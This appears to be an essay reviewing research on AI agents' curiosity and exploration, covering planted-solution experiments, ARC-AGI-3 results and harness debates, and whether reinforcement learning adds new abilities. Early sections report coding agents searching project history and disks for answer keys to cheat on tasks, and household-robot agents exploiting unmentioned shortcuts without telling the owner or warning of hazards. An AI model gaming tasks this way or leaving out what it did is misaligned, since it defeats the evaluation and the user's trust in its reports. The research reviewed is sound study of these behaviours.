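- **Tools.** Taking away a file-editing tool roughly doubled use with one scaffold, SWE-agent, as mentioned earlier. With the other scaffold, Terminus, use rose only from 11.3 to 17.4 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and from 19.0 to 21.5 percent for a version of Command A Reasoning trained on software faults.
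- **Prompts.** With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23 percent of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised that to 29 percent, and adding "Be curious" to 30. An order to investigate every file it discovered brought 37 percent, and became the standard prompt for this benchmark.
- **Fine-tuning.** Command A Reasoning used AppWorld's solutions in 3.7 percent of runs after training on AppWorld tasks, and in 6.3 percent after training on the broader range of terminal tasks. The narrow training gave more successes on a single attempt (44 percent against 35) but slightly fewer tasks solved at least once in ten.

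Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, between 0 and 1 made almost no difference. This fits the view of Amayuelas and colleagues that more varied sampling does not amount to curiosity.

The prompt that led to the most use of planted solutions also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, 44.5 percent compared with 40. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the setups that maximise curiosity also perform best, but their results with tools contradict this. On the original SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b in the SWE-agent scaffold solved 5.8 percent of tasks without the editing tool and 50.8 percent with it, although the tool made the model less likely to look at the planted file.

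An agent that leaves solution.sh unopened after being told to investigate every file has also failed to follow an instruction, and inattention might explain that failure just as well as a lack of interest would. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of training examples meant to teach agents to respond to unexpected observations, and none raised the rate of use.

### Lack of curiosity or refusal to cheat

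An agent might leave an answer key alone because it was trained not to cheat, and that would not show a lack of curiosity. A student might look away from exam answers left on a desk for the same reason.

Engländer and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the agents suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning for three turns after each discovery and sort the unused solutions into five categories. It attributed none of them to suspicion. In 50 to nearly 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent never mentioned the solution in its reasoning. In most of the rest, the agent mentioned it and moved on. No category covered agents that thought using the solution would be cheating, but an agent that said so would probably have been placed under "prefers its own approach", which never exceeded 5 percent.

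This makes it unlikely that the agents openly stated a scruple about using the solutions. But a model trained to pass over answer keys might do so without any sign of the habit in its reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, the "mentioned it and moved on" group made up 45 percent of unused solutions on Terminal-Bench and 21 percent on AppWorld, and it is unclear from those cases why the model moved on.

Renaming the file provided a better check. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, the usual name for a project's introductory notes, gpt-oss-120b opened or otherwise used it in 37.5 percent of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37.1 percent when the file was called solution.sh. An agent has no reason to think that reading a README is cheating, so a rule against cheating can hardly explain why the model left the file closed in the other runs. The check covers one model on one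 benchmark. On AppWorld, where agents used the solution least, the command was labeled as the complete solution to the task, and no version had a neutral label.

The effects of nudges are harder to interpret, because the agent may have needed help noticing the file or permission to use it. Asking the agent, when it came across the file, whether anything it had observed could be relevant raised use of the file from 37 to 53 percent. Telling it to run the file raised use to 95 percent. Engländer and colleagues point out that more reasoning led to more use, which counts against deliberate avoidance. Overall, their evidence makes it unlikely that a norm against cheating is the main explanation on Terminal-Bench, but doesn't rule it out on AppWorld.

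Other work finds similar neglect where no answer key is involved. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failures in which agents changed something without the information they needed. Some agents found a relevant note or document that they could have read without cheating, but they wrote a program that assumed its format instead of reading it. Others used only the commands they already knew and never checked whether the task needed more. *ACCORD* attributes both habits to confident prior expectations that don't fit the environment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) attributes such neglect to training agents on tasks, which it says tends to make them rely too early on what they already know.

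### Newer models

The models in the planted-solution experiments were not the strongest of their day, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun on the leading models of late 2026. Tests of newer coding models suggest that a rerun might produce very different results.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard problems from three large software projects, with three runs each. The agents could read the code but not change it or reach the internet, and Gui had removed any later version that contained the answer. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Typically, a model made an honest attempt, got stuck, searched the project's history for the future fix, and then searched the rest of the disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was to check the installed packages on a problem about building software, which Gui considers ordinary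 engineering.

Similarly, *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent open models tried to obtain or recall existing solutions in 55.5 to 91 percent of runs. In the most extreme setting, 72 percent of runs both retrieved such help and solved the task. A short instruction to work independently cut the attempts to between 0.9 and 14.2 percent. The cheating explanation is therefore plausible in principle, since agents can hold back from answers when told to, but these models did not do so by default.

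Their searches are poor evidence of curiosity. The agents were looking for specific answers in places where software projects tend to leak them, and Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. If a test plants a solution and counts using it as curiosity, it will score models that cheat readily above those that have learned not to. Cheating is still common enough to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records it in 8 percent of runs for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November.

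*Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem. The study put four agents, running GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in charge of a simulated household robot. Each agent carried out 24 requests, such as finding the owner's keys, while patterns that nobody had mentioned developed around it. In one house, an arrow on the floor usually pointed to the room with the requested item, and a puddle spread towards a power strip. Matching houses had the same requests without the patterns.

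Three of the four agents went straight to the right room 14 to 26 percentage points more often when the shortcut worked. None told the owner about the shortcut, and the agents rarely described the patterns they used, although the prompt asked them to explain every action. An agent's failure to mention something in its reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't notice it, including in the planted-solution experiments, where some agents didn't mention the solution.

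The results for the puddle and other growing hazards are more informative. In 60 episodes under standard conditions, the agents warned the owner only once. When the researchers showed them the hazard's development outside the task, every agent said that it was growing. So the models could recognise the danger, and no rule against cheating would have kept them from mentioning it. They may have treated it as outside their job, or never connected what they had seen on separate trips. The experiment measured noticing and reporting, not whether an agent would go out of its way to investigate. When Rahman and colleagues asked the agents to tell the owner about any pattern, all four noticed more, but they also began to report patterns that weren't there.

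## Finding out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

The agents running the household robot could fetch the keys whether or not they noticed the arrow on the floor. In other tests, an agent can't succeed until it finds out how its surroundings work.

In an early test of this kind, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues let GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 press buttons that each gave a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. In the harder version, one button gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the other four did so 40 percent of the time. The best button therefore had a 40 percent chance of giving nothing on the first press, and a player had to go back to it to learn how good it was. The models often abandoned it for the rest of the run, or went on pressing all the buttons about equally. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it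 was told to reason step by step and given a running summary, compiled by other software, of how often each button had given a reward. Those models are long out of date, but a much harder test in 2026 again raised the question of how much such record-keeping helps.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. Anyone can play 25 of them, while the foundation keeps 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a competition. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game responds to some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells, and nothing moves until the player acts. No text explains what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar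 symbols, and they tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives the game FT09 as an example. Small patterned tiles show which surrounding tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, but nobody tells the player that the patterns are clues. FT09 requires the four abilities that ARC Prize says its games test. The player has to act to see what changes (exploration), work out what the patterns mean (modelling), realise that satisfying the clues would complete the level (goal-setting), and choose moves that do so (planning and execution). A game's first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

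These games lack most of what formal tasks provide according to premise 2. The agent has to discover the rules by acting, and it can confirm what counts as success only by succeeding. In this respect, the games are closer to the unlabelled box in the workshop than to a proof.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes.

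### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent earns

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

in the form that *Schema* (2026) gives. With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 earns 100 percent, one that takes 20 earns 25 percent and one that takes 100 earns 1 percent. In practice ARC Prize stops its own test runs at five times the baseline to save money, so an agent that needed 100 actions there would earn nothing.

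Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, at the human pace, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 percent. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains that squaring the ratio penalises brute force. In a 2025 trial competition, the winning program scored 12.58 percent by learning which actions changed the picture and trying as many of them as it could, so that it might win by chance. Reasoning does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count.

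ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, leaving out those who didn't finish. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 8, 9, 10, 15 and 20 actions. The baseline is then 10 actions. The finishers score 115, 115, 100, 44 and 25 percent and the other five score 0, so the average score is 40 percent on a level where "human" performance is 100.

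OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games, so a model scoring 60 percent may be doing better than the average person. Critics object that a test of general intelligence shouldn't set a standard about twice what ordinary people achieve. ARC Prize can reasonably defend the baseline by replying that it wants to know whether AI acquires skills as efficiently as people do, following Chollet's definition of intelligence, and that only people who acquired the skill can show how efficiently it can be done.

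Another objection, from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), is that squaring penalises exploratory actions heavily and favours planning over trial and error. If an agent takes five extra actions on a 10-action level to find out what an unfamiliar key does, its score for that level drops from 100 to 44 percent. What it learns may save actions on later levels, which count for more, but exploring beyond what the game requires loses points. OpenAI also notes that the models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them, so they have no particular reason to limit their actions.

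The score also combines the actions an agent takes to learn the rules with those it takes to use them. Suppose a typical person takes 15 actions to work out a level and 25 more to complete it, partly because they wander. An agent that takes 20 actions to work it out and 12 to complete it scores better, with a total of 32 actions against 40, although it explored less efficiently than the person. Comparing how people and models learn requires other evidence. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) may provide some, in its recordings of people thinking aloud while they play.

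### Early failures

Every leading model scored below 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.5 percent, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1 percent. The next versions did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays and found three common kinds of failure.

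Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth it had seen another key pour paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to copy the pattern in the corner.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. Such comparisons could have been useful first guesses, but the models wasted actions testing moves from the other games.

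Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding how. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level could be completed despite the mistake. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the outlines to fill them and never recovered.

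Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then drop it. In a game based on reflection, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi.

The models in these examples explored in the sense that they tried actions and saw the results. But they were poor at working out rules from the results, and at testing a rule that had just led to success. A bonus for visiting new places, like the bonuses used for *Montezuma's Revenge*, would not have fixed either problem.

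### Results from July to December

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), completed five public games that no model had beaten. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

ARC Prize now tests some models in two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every developer, gives the model the current state of the game and carries forward any notes the model writes in its replies. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations and preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the latest models.

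| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, another November model, reached 99.1 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, using the provider adapter, was the first model to score 100 percent.

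Many smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3, and their results show that reasoning from supplied evidence differs from finding the evidence. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, the solver sees examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 percent on that test in October but 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 and 2.6 percent. Harnesses may account for part of the gap, but the pattern fits the suspicion behind premise 2, that a system can be good at problems someone has laid out for it but poor at discovering the rules. The leading models now do well on both tests, so the gap isn't a permanent feature of language models.

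The competition uses stricter conditions. Entrants must publish their programs, which run without internet access on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent in the results announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of 100 percent, and nobody won it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, running the open language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent forms a hypothesis about a game's rules, tests it with a short batch of actions, and records the result in files that it can read after its context has filled up. It keeps lists of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, as well as reusable scripts.

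Frieder's agent has no separate component trained to choose what to try, and its weights don't change during the test games. A general language model chooses its experiments, working in a harness that makes it easy to keep track of hypotheses. One submission used weights trained with reinforcement learning, so some of its skill at exploring may have come from practice. The agent still did far better than the first frontier models, and it used nothing like Pathak and Burda's curiosity rewards.

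### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, in the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI, because it thought a model that solved a game might still need much more exploration than a person.

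Astra's notes help explain the result. It reduced each game to a compact set of symbols for the objects, their positions and how the controls changed them. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another note listed operations such as rotating and lengthening with the coordinates of the cells that performed them. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

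With a model of this kind, an agent can work out what ten moves would do without making any of them. This saves actions and makes errors easier to detect. If the rules predict that a block will stop at a wall and the block passes through, at least one rule is wrong. Opus 4.7 lacked such a check in ka59 and took success on the first level as confirmation of a false rule.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go and one to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to the first two conditions that Amayuelas and colleagues set for a curious agent, predicting the environment and updating from interaction. It doesn't show that Astra met their third condition, choosing actions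 in order to learn from them. The low action counts are consistent with that, but also with an agent that tries obvious things, reasons well about the results and plans short routes.

Astra is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, before bonuses. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed, which is what matters for learning from exploration, but not how much computation the player used to interpret that experience.

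### Whether the harness supplies the ability

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other, with the same weights. If the harness caused the difference, the higher score might not be evidence of what the model can do.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its earlier moves and its brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the context could hold at most 42 grids, fewer than the number of moves in some levels.

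OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning, and it used compaction, which summarizes old parts of a conversation instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it generated a sixth as much text.

On one reading, then, the model could already explore, but its lack of memory held it back. The adapter gives it no information about the games and no suggestions for what to try next. A person who forgot every plan and inference after each move would also play badly, and nobody would blame a lack of curiosity. Chollet partly accepted this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but calls general settings fair if they are "available to all API users", meaning anyone who connects their own software to the model.

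On the other reading, the harness supplies part of the ability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that when ARC Prize turned the model's reasoning effort down to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. ARC Prize also notes that a model still has some memory in the standard harness, because it can write down whatever it chooses to keep, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what will be worth remembering is part of learning, so an agent that needs software to do this for it lacks an ability that people have.

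The scores at low reasoning settings, however, may support the memory explanation. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 percent with low effort. A little reasoning is unlikely to make a model worse at these games. With no reasoning effort, Astra may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward. With low effort, it may have done more of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discarded.

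Memory can't fully explain Astra's results, because OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3 percent. With the same kind of help, Astra scored 99.9 percent on games that ARC Prize describes as significantly harder than the public ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent. The model therefore improved a great deal between July and September, whichever harness is used. TNW rightly warns against comparing Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9, since that mixes the improvement in the model with the change of harness.

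Some specialised harnesses supply a method as well as a memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues present one, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema requires the model to decide which parts of the picture are objects, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. It raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 percent. The gain is somewhat inflated, since Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80 percent with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. But a rise of that size still means that Sol could do each step when told to, and usually didn't organise the steps that way itself. This looks more like a gap in propensity, or what the model tended to do, than in capability.

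A method that works on some games may fail on others. When researchers at Duke University built a harness with three public games in mind, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize took this as a reason to exclude such harnesses from its official scores. A later entry from Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, won first place for papers in December. According to Faisal, it gives the model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. So the entry improves the model's memory rather than giving it advice about the games.

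Training on similar tasks might also explain some of the progress. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that companies' models had probably trained on many tasks resembling the first two ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 had correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses without being told the code. A company could also generate thousands of imitation games and train a model to explore them. To guard against this, ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones, and it found no sign of the problem when it analysed Astra. Practising on games would still be a kind of learning, but the scores would then be weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar environments in general.

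The evidence suggests that the provider adapter helps the model by preserving its memory, while harnesses such as Schema help by telling it how to investigate. The standard-harness scores, obtained without either kind of help, refute the claim that language models cannot learn rules by exploring. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on that harness with only its own notes to rely on. These scores don't show whether the model would retain anything it learned after the game ended.

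### What the games leave untested

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a goal that its designer chose. The standard instructions don't tell the agent what that goal is, but they begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", so the agent has been told that there is one to find. It also gets confirmation whenever it completes a level. ARC Prize says that the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear", but this is true only of the intermediate goals an agent sets while it works out the designer's goal. An agent that pursued a different final goal, such as making attractive patterns with the tiles, would score zero.

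Exploration in these games is also always a means to winning. The scores show that leading models can investigate an unfamiliar device when success depends on it, but the games don't test whether they would touch the workshop's box without being asked. The household-robot results give some reason to doubt that they would.

The games also lack several difficulties of real exploration. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so random events can't distract an agent that seeks surprise. A player can restart a level, and some games allow undoing a move, whereas some real-world actions can't be undone. The screen shows only a few kinds of object, and nearly all of them matter, so deciding what deserves attention is much easier than in a house or a laboratory. ARC Prize acknowledges that the environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and says it isn't claiming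 that Astra is AGI.

In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation. It has since begun developing ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the test is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It is unclear from this description whether ARC-AGI-4 will require agents to choose their own goals, because an agent could invent a new solution to a problem chosen by the test's designers.

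## Whether exploration teaches a model anything lasting

An agent that has worked out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game usually loses them, along with the rest of its context, when the game ends. A person would remember some of the game when starting the next one. How much this difference matters depends on where an AI system can store what it finds out.

### Weights, context and files

Suppose the workshop model discovers that pulling the lever twice lights the left lamp. There are three places where that discovery could go.

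| Place | What it retains | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General skills and facts, blended together | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | A training run, the risk of damaging other skills, and new tests |
| Context | The exact record of recent observations | Until the session ends or the harness removes it | Limited space, and more computation as it grows |
| Files outside the model | Whatever the agent or harness chose to write down | Until someone deletes them | Writing, finding and rereading them, and losing whatever nobody recorded |

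A file affects the model only when the harness puts its text back into the context. This works well for a rule such as "pull twice for the left lamp", but less well for a skill like the mathematician's "nose" that Gowers described, because nobody knows how to write it down. Still, an agent that can keep files may learn something lasting even if its weights never change.

### The argument from experience

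Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that training on human data is reaching its limits, and that future agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. David Silver led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In their view, a system that imitates human thought also inherits its errors. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. They want agents to have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, and to be rewarded based on the consequences of their actions instead of a person's opinion of those actions.

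One of the essay's main examples of learning from experience is DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. The essay therefore doesn't support the claim that systems strong in formal reasoning learn nothing from experience.

Sutton was harsher about language models in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and don't adjust when something unexpected happens. When Patel mentioned their success in mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like planning, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. This resembles the difference between finding a proof and investigating the unlabelled box.

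In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, a model will need to keep learning after release, however much training it had before.

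Patel answered Sutton in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He called imitation "short horizon RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token. The two differ, though, because a model that imitates text is scored against words people have already written, and its output changes nothing in the world. Patel's stronger point is that imitation can give a model enough ability to start learning from real outcomes, much as fossil fuels helped to build a civilisation even though they will run out. Without that start, a model would fail at nearly every hard problem and have almost no successes to learn from.

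Two other replies are that developers already train models by trial and error, and that context and notes serve as memory after release. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the second reply, since the best agents adjust to unexpected events within a game. Whether trial and error teaches a model anything new is more disputed.

### Reliability and ability

A model may get better at a test because it can solve new problems, or because it solves familiar ones more often. Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

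pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts (its pass@1), it has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) and a 92 percent chance in 50 (pass@50). If training raises pass@1 to 60 percent, twelve times as high, pass@50 rises only from 92 to nearly 100 percent. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it solves them.

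Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower its success rate when it is given many. In this invented example with two problems, the trained model does far better with one attempt, but the original model does better with 14 or more.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 92% |
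| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

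Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid argument. They concluded that training made the model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and did not add new reasoning. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, enabled models to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

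Later work partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29, each within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued another training run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method lost 6.3 percent of the problems the original could solve and gained 5.4 percent. With a modified version of the method, it lost 2.8 percent and gained 6.3 percent, so the narrowing is at least partly due to the training method.

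*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. Its pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets the early rise as the model discovering reasoning patterns that had been dormant since the first stage of training, and calls that stage a rigid upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Whether an ability was dormant before training is hard to test. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so in a strict sense every proof it could ever write is there from the start. A claim that a solution was already present therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets. Even a test with many attempts can miss a solution, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has an 88 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row.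 If training turned a one-in-a-billion chance of success into an even chance, most people would call the result a new ability.

### Training that reached new problems

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can control what the model has already learned. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it before. In one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights never succeeded in 128 attempts.

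Training with a reward only for complete solutions failed, because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This didn't produce complete solutions either, but they later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100 percent. In related experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of them, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

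In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe could also see how the new ability developed. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within a fixed number of tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The initial training contained no such shortcuts.

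Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first became better at single steps, then began to combine them, and later reused the combinations on other problems. Imitating its own successful attempts worked less well, because a successful attempt could include invalid steps and the model copied those too. Reinforcement learning also used the failures, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failed attempts.

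Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a language model with 4 billion weights that simplified logical circuits. One shortcut it learned was to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because the part in brackets is always false. No example had shown it and no training problem had required it, yet the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

These gains depended on what the model already knew. In the string experiment, shortcuts developed only if the initial training had included runs of successive reductions. The same number of scattered reductions was not enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems after it had seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the model made no progress, although it could solve each part separately.

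A few worked solutions can give a model the starting point it lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the edge of its ability. They chose 20 problems near that edge, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can extend the edge of a model's ability, but here the models learned partly from a teacher's solutions and not only from their own exploration.

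Acting in an environment may also help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained agents to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73. The reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage over the imitation version is more convincing, since it solved nine questions that the imitation version didn't and missed only one that the imitation version solved.

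Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit about 16 times as frequent as the rarest, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. After practice on common digits, the network could recognise fewer digits within a given number of attempts. Practice on rare digits let it recognise more at first, but eventually fewer, as it forgot the common ones. Networks that started from random weights did not show this decline.

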